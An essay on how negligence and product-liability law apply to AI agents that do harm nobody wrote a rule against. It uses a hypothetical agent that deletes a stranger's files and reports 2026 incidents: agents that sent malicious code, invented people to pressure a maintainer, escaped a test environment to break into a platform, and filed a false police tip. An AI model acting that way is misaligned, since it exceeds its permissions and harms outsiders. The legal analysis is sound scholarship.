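# Liability for unsafe AI behaviour that no written standard covers

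## Written standards and the general duties behind them

The law on liability for unsafe AI behaviour determines who is responsible, and to whom, when an AI system does harm. Courts and regulators developed most of it for railways, medicines and cars, and now have to apply it to software that writes, advises and increasingly acts. The hard cases involve AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, sending messages, filling in forms, and editing and deleting files. An agent can do damage in a way that nobody thought to forbid, and it is then unclear which law, if any, applies.

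### Rules beforehand, duties afterwards

The law controls dangerous products through written standards and general duties. A written standard is a statute, regulation, technical norm or code that specifies in advance what a product or its maker must do. A standard for car headlamps, for example, sets a brightness, so a manufacturer can measure the lamp and know before the first sale whether it passes. A general duty is a broad requirement such as "take reasonable care" or "do not sell unsafe products". Compliance with it cannot be measured in the same way, so a court or regulator has to decide what the duty required in the particular case, usually after somebody has been harmed.

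Written standards tell makers in advance what is required and can prevent the first injury, but they cover only the dangers their drafters thought of. General duties can cover other dangers, though the maker learns late, and sometimes expensively, what the duty required.

Most general duties belong to tort, the branch of private law that lets a person who suffers a wrong sue whoever is responsible, without needing a contract or a prosecutor. The most common tort is negligence, which is causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for harm it causes, often without proof that anyone was careless. Each legal regime has its own test for which safety shortcomings count as defects. A claimant who wins on either ground receives damages, a sum meant to put her, as far as money can, in the position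 she would have been in without the wrong.

Some regulators also have a general power, called defect authority, to compel a recall when a product poses an unreasonable risk, even if it breaks no standard. The US vehicle safety agency has this power over cars.

Damages, recalls and fines serve different purposes. Suppose a batch of cars leaves the factory with weak brakes and one of them crashes. Damages compensate the injured driver. They don't require the maker to repair the rest of the batch, though the prospect of more lawsuits may persuade it to act. A recall gets those cars repaired without compensating the driver. A fine goes to the state, so it neither compensates the driver nor gets the cars repaired. The distinction matters for new AI laws because the figure in the headline is nearly always the fine.

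### What written standards ask of model developers

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other firms often build it into their own products. The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or business. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law aimed at developers of the most capable models.

The EU's AI Act is the broadest written standard. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of such models in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first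 requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

A one-page list from a law firm, Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), fits in everything a developer has to do. There are ten entries. Every developer, with some exceptions for free open-source models, must:

- keep technical documentation;
- give information to the firms that build on the model;
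- have a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- cooperate with the authorities;
- appoint a representative in Europe if it is based elsewhere.

The other four entries come from *Article 55* of the Act and apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model harms public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a scale that affects the whole EU market. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. None of the ten entries specifies anything a model must not do.

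A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. The European Commission offers its transparency and copyright chapters to all developers as a way to demonstrate compliance, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. The safety and security chapter is the closest the EU comes to regulating how a model behaves, but each signatory writes its own safety framework, stating how much risk it will accept.

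The Act bans some AI systems outright. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or carry out certain kinds of social scoring. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that an amendment added systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, effective 2 December 2026. These bans mostly cover uses that someone would choose to build or offer a system for, and they do not cover an agent that ends up interfering in a stranger's affairs while doing an ordinary task.

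The Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems do not help much either. They apply to safety components of regulated products and to eight listed areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

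California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

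SB 53 describes conduct by models, including acts that would be murder, extortion or theft if a human committed them, but only within its definition of "catastrophic risk". That definition sets a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and it determines which risks developers must discuss in their frameworks. If a model commits a smaller theft, its developer has not violated SB 53 as long as it has an honest framework and follows it.

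New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating a text close to California's, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 went further by barring developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The negotiated text dropped that clause, which was a limited form of general duty.

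A standards committee can list the handful of ways a toaster can hurt someone, but nobody can list what a general-purpose model might do for millions of users. Legislators therefore regulated what they could describe, the developer's own process, which is why the rules require so much paperwork and contain so few prohibitions. This is a defensible approach to prevention, because a developer who has to look for dangers will find some of them. But a developer can meet every written duty and its model can still do something harmful, in which case the written duties mostly require a report.

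Even the reporting has been patchy. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers were still weeks from taking effect, so the episode is weak evidence of how the duty will work now.

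Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act is already out of date. Its drafters assumed that a system has a definable boundary when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that developer and deployer have clearly separate roles. Agents undermine all three assumptions, and Gardhouse and colleagues propose a change of course in regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar complaint but concludes that new statutes should be rare. Dickinson argues that legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and that rulemaking procedures are now so cumbersome that agencies struggle to revise a bad guess. Tort, contract and criminal law never depended on that guess, so Dickinson considers them as ready for AI as they were for the printing press.

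The EU's experience supports the complaint, because it wrote its rules before agents were widely used and has since had to postpone a large part of them. But Dickinson's conclusion needs more support than that. A tort claim requires a victim who has suffered a loss the law recognises, can find out and prove what caused it, and thinks the sum at stake is worth a lawsuit. A written duty to report incidents makes sense partly because victims often don't meet all of these conditions.

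### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The agents also had access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, in 10 of 122 runs, that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

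The outsider affected most was a maintainer of an open-source project, one of the people who decide what goes into software anyone can use. An agent submitted malicious code to the project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Other people received messages and files intended to get them, or their coding tools, to run harmful code. GitHub, the platform where much of this happened, confirmed that some of the activity violated its terms of service. It worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had approached.

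AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. In its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) maintained that finding but still called the incident serious. It had earlier reported that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding. The numbers are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters and was testing configurations that no customer can buy.

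GitHub's terms covered some of the agent's behaviour, and a human who did the same might well be prosecuted under computer-misuse statutes, but those rules apply to account holders and human offenders. No written standard for model developers prohibited a model from inventing people to wear down a stranger. AISI had not told the agent not to do this either. It explains that the need for such an instruction had not been clear with earlier models.

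The other set of cases comes from *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Anthropic's Claude models running commands on an outside organisation's server, reaching data that the owner had put behind a token or a fee, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so others cannot easily check its judgement of the impact.

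One organisation, Anthropic, did come forward after one of its models submitted a false tip to a police website. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The form indicated that the sender might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records listed the tip as spam and that it never reached the police. The department knew nothing about it until Anthropic got in touch on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. The department said in a statement that technology companies "must take all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems sending false information to law enforcement.

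That sentence effectively imposes a general duty of care without calling it one. Little else was available. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to give a false report to the police, but only if the person knows the report is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew there was a report.

Neither incident would support a strong lawsuit, because negligence and product liability both require damage. The maintainer lost some time and probably some peace of mind, and the Philadelphia police noticed no loss. Courts are reluctant to treat annoyance or a narrow escape as damage, so a case with actual damage is needed to show what the general duties can do.

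### The deleted files

Suppose a small firm is running out of the space it rents on a shared server. It tells an AI agent, which runs on another company's general-purpose model, to free some storage. The agent deletes a folder belonging to a stranger who rents space on the same server and has never dealt with the firm or the model's developer. The folder held the only copies of family photographs and work in progress for paying clients. Nobody had given the agent any instructions about other people's files, and the server allowed the deletion.

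The written standards give the stranger very little help. Clearing storage is not one of the AI Act's eight high-risk areas, so the high-risk rules would not apply even if they were already in force. One person's lost folder falls far short of a systemic risk to the EU, and even further short of California's threshold of a billion dollars in damage or fifty casualties. The stranger could complain to the AI Office through a tool now open to anyone, but would need to point to a breach of the Act, and there may not be one. At most, somebody might argue that the loss is serious enough for the developer to report, but a report would not bring back the photographs or pay for the client work.

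The client work has a price because somebody had agreed to pay for it. The photographs have almost no market value, though they may matter far more to their owner. Some regimes, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also treat private and professional losses differently.

The stranger wants damages from the firm that gave the instruction or from the developer whose model carried it out in this way. The other people who keep files on that server want the agent to stop doing this, and paying the stranger would not by itself make it stop.

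## How negligence law judges conduct that no rule describes

The stranger whose folder the agent deleted can sue in negligence without citing a written standard. In the United States, the stranger would have to prove that five things are each more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of care; the defendant breached it; the breach was a factual cause of the harm; the breach was also a proximate cause, meaning that its link to the harm is close enough for liability to be fair; and the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

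Judges in each state made most of this law case by case. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, notes that tort law varies considerably even within the United States. It covers developers whose models inflict large-scale harm or help somebody else inflict it, and its analysis starts with negligence.

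### Who is owed care

Duty is the easiest element for the stranger to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company must take reasonable care to avoid harming the person or property of anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The stranger need not have dealt with the developer. In one of their examples, which is close to this case, a user gives a general-purpose model an innocent goal, such as making money, and the model pursues it by hacking into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer is plausibly liable under existing law if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

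A court can still rule that a class of defendants owes no duty to a class of victims. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, thinks some courts might do this for distant victims of a free public service. Someone who rents space on the same server as a customer is not a very distant victim.

### What reasonable care costs

The lack of a written standard matters most at the next step, breach. A court has to decide how much care a reasonable developer would have taken, and the best-known method comes from a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour.

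In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, and one barge drifted off, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The barge's attendant, who might have raised the alarm in time, had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether his absence was negligent, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L. Herbosch (2025) likewise writes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that liability arises only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. Few precautions prevent every accident, so the fair comparison is between the burden of a precaution and the part of the expected harm it would have prevented.

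Suppose the storage agent carries out 2 million tasks a year and wrongly deletes somebody's files once in every 10,000 tasks, at a cost of $5,000 each time. The developer could add a confirmation step, in which the agent describes each deletion and waits for a person to approve it. The step would cost $400,000 a year and prevent 80% of the losses.

| Illustrative year | Without the step | With the step |
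|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deletions | 200 | 40 |
| Losses to victims | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of the step | $0 | $400,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |

The step costs $400,000 and prevents $800,000 in losses, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. But if preventing the last $200,000 of losses would cost another $900,000, reasonable care would not require it, and the 40 remaining victims would have no claim in negligence.

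The result depends on an error rate that the stranger does not know. If the rate is below one wrongful deletion in 20,000 tasks, the step would cost more than it saved and the developer could lawfully leave it out. The developer is best placed to measure the rate, but Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their products' risks, because the results can become evidence against them.

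The formula also requires a price for every loss, so it works poorly for losses such as family photographs. Jurors may never hear of it. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The confirmation step costs 20 cents a task, which most jurors would probably think worth paying.

### When nobody else takes the precaution

The developer might reply that none of its competitors uses a confirmation step. A similar defence failed in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's tugboat cases. Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast lost two of the barges in a gale. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply receivers. Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and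 courts ultimately decide what care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case in the debate about AI laboratories to argue that custom cannot override reasonable practice.

Industry custom still counts as evidence, for or against a developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practices as a strong sign of negligence. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already have approval settings for risky operations. A developer would struggle to argue that asking for approval before a deletion is impractical if its rivals' agents do so.

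Choi accepts that following an industry's standards is normally not enough to avoid liability if the whole industry lags behind. But Choi suggests that the "customary care" standard, which courts apply to doctors and lawyers, might suit AI developers better, because AI methods are changing quickly and software engineers have never agreed on what reasonable development looks like. Under that standard, a doctor is liable only for departing from an established practice of the profession, and following a respectable minority school is a defence. AI developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

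This would make negligence much harder to prove. If no developer had adopted the confirmation step, omitting it would be the custom, and the stranger would have to show that the omission was obviously unacceptable. AI developers' customs also lack the long training and licensing boards that support medical customs, and developers are under commercial pressure to release quickly.

### Looking at the people who built it

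Choi's main argument for negligence is that it directs attention to the people who make AI systems. Engineers can dissociate themselves from the harm under regulation based on a model's computing power, or under product liability, which focuses on unsafe features. In a negligence case, the court examines how carefully they designed, tested, released and maintained the system. For the deleted folder, the court would ask whether anyone had tested the agent on shared storage, what happened to earlier complaints, and who decided to release the agent without a confirmation step.

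A court can answer these questions without knowing why a neural network produced a particular output. Ramakrishnan points out that courts already judge carmakers by their policies, their release decisions and the fatality rates of their product lines. Courts also judge careless people without understanding how the brain works.

Collecting this evidence could easily cost more than the $5,000 at stake. A victim can sometimes rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone. The classic example is a barrel of flour that falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. An older version of the doctrine requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, which is hard to apply when one company trains a model and another deploys it. A newer version requires only that this type of accident ordinarily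 happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Ramakrishnan would build on the newer version, so that proof of a clear malfunction would be enough to get the victim's case to a jury, which could still find that the developer had been careful.

How far to trust that inference depends on how many developers use the confirmation step. In the invented figures, wrongful deletions are five times as common without the step as with it. If half of all developers left it out and their agents did equal amounts of work, five in six wrongful deletions would come from careless developers' agents. If nearly every developer included it, most of the remaining deletions would come from careful developers' agents, and the inference would usually be wrong.

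### Whether care would have saved the files

The stranger also has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. The confirmation step prevents 80% of wrongful deletions, so it would more likely than not have saved this folder, and the stranger can recover the whole loss.

The same rule gives a strange result when the precaution is less effective. If the step cost $200,000 and prevented only 30% of deletions, it would still prevent $300,000 of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. But each of the 200 victims could show only a 30% chance that it would have helped, so they would all lose their cases and the developer would pay nothing.

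Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice. When a doctor's carelessness has deprived a patient of a chance of recovery, courts can award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. Each of the 200 victims would then receive $1,500, and the developer would pay $300,000 altogether, which equals the harm it should have prevented. Courts have mostly confined this "loss of chance" rule to medicine, so a court would have to extend it.

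Ramakrishnan thinks judges already have enough room to help. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a particular type of accident, and that type of accident then happened, a jury could find that the negligence had caused it. This reasoning fits the stranger's case well, because deleting files without asking is careless for the very reason that it risks destroying the wrong ones.

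Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes market share liability for cases where the victim cannot tell whose model did the damage. Each company would pay according to its share of sales. California's Supreme Court adopted the idea in 1980 for DES, a drug whose harm appeared many years after patients took it. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it elsewhere, partly because they look for practically identical products.

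For AI agents, good records would be a better solution. Yao wants developers and deployers to keep tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals. If the company responsible for logging had no proper record, a court could draw conclusions against it.

### How much the developer had to foresee

Proximate cause usually depends on foreseeability. Lior argues that it is enough for the general type of failure to be foreseeable, because otherwise the alignment problem itself would become a defence. The developer might say that nobody could have predicted that its agent would treat a neighbour's folder as spare space. A specific alignment failure, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it, is very hard to predict. But experts warn about such failures all the time, and companies release their systems knowing that the problem exists.

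Choi likewise writes that the precise manner of injury does not matter if the developer should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. Choi also gives little weight to the argument that the model is an independent actor whose conduct breaks the chain of causation. California has since ruled out one version of that argument by statute. Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability just by saying the system acted autonomously.

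Lior's approach could go too far. If it were enough to foresee that "AI may do something harmful", every harm would be foreseeable and proximate cause would no longer limit liability. The deleted folder was foreseeable in a more specific way, since any engineer could predict that an agent told to free storage might delete something a person still needs. The agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer is a harder case, since even AISI had not seen a need to forbid that. Now that AISI has published what happened, the next developer will find it difficult to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

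Yao accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty but objects that it does not show how to divide the fault. The firm that gave the instruction could also have foreseen that agents sometimes go wrong. Yao would have courts look for four things in the agent's log:

- whether a person set the overall goal;
- whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act;
- whether the act fell within the permissions the agent had;
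- whether the agent did something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting a third party, without confirmation.

Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Because the agent had chosen how to pursue the man's goal, Yao would look first to the companies that let an agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, unless the user had knowingly given it blanket authority.

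The case of the deleted folder is similar. The firm asked for more space, the agent chose whose files to delete, and the server's permissions allowed it. Whoever built the agent without a confirmation step would bear most of the fault, though the hosting company might share some for letting one customer's agent delete another's files.

Lior partly answers Yao with joint and several liability, which would let the stranger collect the full sum from any one of the companies that controlled the agent. The companies would still have to divide that sum among themselves, and Yao's questions would help them do so. Herbosch adds that a user's responsibility should grow with its ability to make an informed decision. A firm that ignored a clear warning about shared servers should bear more responsibility than one that received none.

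Some of the fault may belong to the stranger, because keeping the only copy of paid work on a shared server is careless. In *Carroll Towing*, the court reduced what the barge's owner could recover for the sinking because the owner's employee, the bargee, was absent. In a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault, a jury that assigned the stranger 10% of the blame would cut a $5,000 award to $4,500.

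### When somebody misuses the agent

A business rival could hide an instruction in a document the agent will read, making it delete the stranger's folder. The rival would plainly be liable but may be impossible to find. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that the modern trend is to excuse a defendant if the third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse of their models, so it would be hard for them to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. But courts have sometimes relied on policy grounds to protect gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, and states may differ in how they treat AI developers.

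Ramakrishnan's examples show how widely the results can vary. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised that somebody who holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use, but car dealers have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to steal cryptocurrency, and thinks the developer should not be liable merely for releasing the model. The same lessons are useful to honest people, and a developer afraid of lawsuits might stop offering them.

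That reasoning is little help to the developer in the case of the planted instruction. Choi notes that courts have sometimes found hijackers foreseeable, and nobody benefits from an agent that obeys them.

### When the loss is only money

Courts readily compensate injury to people and property, along with the financial losses that follow from it. They are much less willing to compensate pure economic loss, which is money lost without such injury. Choi explains that these losses can spread almost without limit, so courts prefer to leave them to contracts. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on a careless audit prepared for someone else.

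The stranger's claim for lost client work could depend on whether the erased folder counts as damaged property. If it does, the lost fees follow from that damage and the stranger can claim them. If not, the fees are pure economic loss and the claim will probably fail, however careless the developer was. American courts have disagreed about whether erased data is property damage, often in disputes over insurance policies. The law restricts claims for emotional distress in similar ways, so the stranger is unlikely to receive much for losing the photographs.

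Ramakrishnan thinks this leaves a serious gap. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer has no ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to cover agents whose behaviour would be fraud or another serious wrong if a person did it.

### Harm that care would not have prevented

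Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes a more basic objection to negligence. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, he argues that it fails when a model develops harmful behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because the victim must identify something the developer should have done differently and there may be no such thing. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and wider use of punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation.

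Courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. These activities are uncommon and put other people at serious risk even when the person responsible is careful, so that person pays for any injury that results. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares advanced AI to these activities.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision to release a model negligent in itself. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that said this would be admitting that it had released something it could not control. Developers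 instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

This answers Weil's objection only when the remaining danger is too great to justify releasing the model. When the benefits are greater than the danger, release is reasonable, and victims such as the 40 people who lose files despite the confirmation step bear their own losses.

Ramakrishnan defends this result by arguing that a model helps many people who never pay its developer. A developer that had to pay for every harm but could not charge for every benefit might withhold useful information, such as safe doses of a medicine. Weil would address this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would still leave developers with a reason to suppress the particular answers that lead to lawsuits.

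I find no such difficulty in the storage example.

Compensating the last 40 victims would cost $200,000 a year, or ten cents a task, which the developer could add to its price without withdrawing anything useful. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, suggests distinguishing such cases by the nature of the remaining risk, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Small, regular losses from file deletion are easy to insure, but Logue thinks losses from financial advice are not, because a market crash hits everyone at once.

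Weil's proposal would probably not help these 40 people, though. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity so dangerous, and lost folders are not the harm that leads people to compare AI to dynamite. Courts are also reluctant to add to the list of such activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and they rarely apply this liability to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession. An influential modern summary of American tort law excludes activities in common use, which will make strict liability harder to argue for as powerful models spread.

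The proposal fits catastrophes better, but a developer may not have enough money to pay for one. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, which would save it from bankruptcy.

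A jury seems unlikely to give a company credit for its care after a trillion-dollar disaster. Punitive damages in smaller cases might do more to encourage care, because the company would still have money to lose. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that damages cannot give a company enough reason to avoid harm that exceeds the value of everything it owns. If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation to tort law for the most advanced AI.

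## How product defect tests apply to a model's behaviour

The 40 people a year who lose files despite the confirmation step have no claim in negligence, because the developer was careful. They might have one in product liability, which starts from the condition of the product rather than its makers' conduct. But most American courts came to judge whether a design is unsafe by weighing risks against costs, much as they do in negligence. Whether the 40 have a claim therefore depends on which test of defect their state applies.

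### From one rule to three kinds of defect

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's Supreme Court held a manufacturer strictly liable for a power tool that injured the man using it. Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published a similar rule as section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Restatements summarise judge-made law and are not binding, but courts often adopt them.

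Under section 402A, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business was careful. In the official commentary, "unreasonably dangerous" means more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The stranger was neither a user nor a consumer of the agent, but courts soon let bystanders sue too.

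A product can be defective without breaking any written standard. In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp.* (1972), a bread truck crashed, a metal hasp that held the trays in place snapped, and the trays pushed the driver through the windscreen. The seller argued that the hasp could not be called defective without proof of a standard that knowledgeable people had set for such parts. The Supreme Court of California still upheld the verdict for the driver.

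The Institute approved a successor to section 402A in 1997. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints, divides defects into three kinds:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe.
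- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

*Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), a California Supreme Court opinion, gives an example of each kind of product defect from earlier cases: the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes (manufacturing), an earthmover without rear-view mirrors (design), and a telescope with poor instructions for fitting its sun filter (warnings).

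Only manufacturing defects lead to fully strict liability. The most disputed part of the new Restatement was its test for design defects. Henderson, Patterson and colleagues (1997), in *Restatement Third, Torts*, acknowledge that this test rests on the same balancing that courts use in negligence. James Henderson was one of the two law professors who drafted the Restatement.

### Why learned behaviour fits badly

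A developer chooses the data, training method and tests, but nobody writes down what the model will do. Ramakrishnan describes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, as "discovered rather than designed", because training is an automated process of trial and error.

In the soda bottle example, the one bad bottle differs in some way from the 9,999 good ones. The storage agent also fails once in 10,000 times, but every copy of it is the same, so there is no faulty copy to compare with a sound one. The copy that deleted the stranger's folder may have done a dozen other jobs properly that morning.

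That makes the behaviour look more like a design defect, which all units share. But no engineer decided that the agent should treat a neighbour's folder as spare space, so the stranger cannot point to a design decision and propose a better one. A warning defect is no easier to prove if the behaviour first appeared after release, because a developer can be expected to warn only of risks it knows or should know about.

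Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that inadequate training data could count as a manufacturing defect, depending on what the "product" is. If the product includes the training process, the data are part of the design. If the product is only the finished set of parameters, the data resemble a component or raw material, and bad data resemble bad steel. An injured stranger would then not have to show that the developer was careless or that a better design existed to win.

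Herbosch concedes that no established case law treats data this way and that wrong outputs have other causes. The argument is strongest when data that the developer meant to be correct contain errors, such as tumours labelled as healthy tissue in a medical data set. It is much weaker for the deleted folder, because the agent may have learned to delete too freely when training rewarded it for freeing space, and every example in the data could have been what the developer intended.

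The reasons for strict liability in manufacturing cases apply well to a model's errors. According to Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, the Restatement reasons that strict liability encourages investment in safety and spares victims an expensive argument about fault. It also reasons that manufacturers choose how much to spend on quality control, knowing that a predictable number of flawed products will get through. An AI developer that releases an agent with a known error rate makes the same choice. There seems to be little reason to deny recovery to people harmed by the agent's errors when people harmed by a flawed bottle can recover, except that the law set its categories of defect before anyone sold products like this.

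### What an ordinary user would expect

Some states still judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect. The developer will argue that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. Herbosch agrees that expectations must be reasonable, and that it is hard to say what people can reasonably expect of an agent that is bound to be imperfect.

The outcome depends a lot on how specifically the users' expectation is defined. Few users expect an agent never to make an error, but nearly all would expect it to leave other people's files alone when clearing out their storage. If the expectation is defined that narrowly, a stranger whose files the agent deleted has a good case.

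The low error rate helps the developer, though. A user who knew that the agent went wrong once in 10,000 tasks might consider that a good rate, and a developer could publish the figure to lower expectations. Users benefit from a fast agent, but nobody consulted the stranger who loses the folder. The California Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. Justice Tobriner wrote that a product's poor reputation should not reduce its maker's responsibility, and cited a lawnmower that a jury could find defective even though any buyer could see its unguarded hole. In California, a product must therefore meet consumer expectations at a minimum, but it can still be found defective if it does.

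Henderson and colleagues argue that consumer expectations are too vague to serve as a separate test. In their view, a reasonable consumer can expect only a reasonably designed product with reasonable warnings, so a court still has to work out what a reasonable design is.

### What would count as a safer design

Under the Third Restatement, the stranger would have to propose an alternative design that was available when the developer sold the agent. The obvious choice is the confirmation step, which prevents twice as much loss as it costs, so the agent without it is probably defective. Courts have long accepted that a missing safety device can make a design unsafe. In *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), the driver of an earthmover could not see anybody standing between 1 and 48 feet behind it, and the Supreme Court of California thought a jury could blame the manufacturer for not fitting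 two mirrors.

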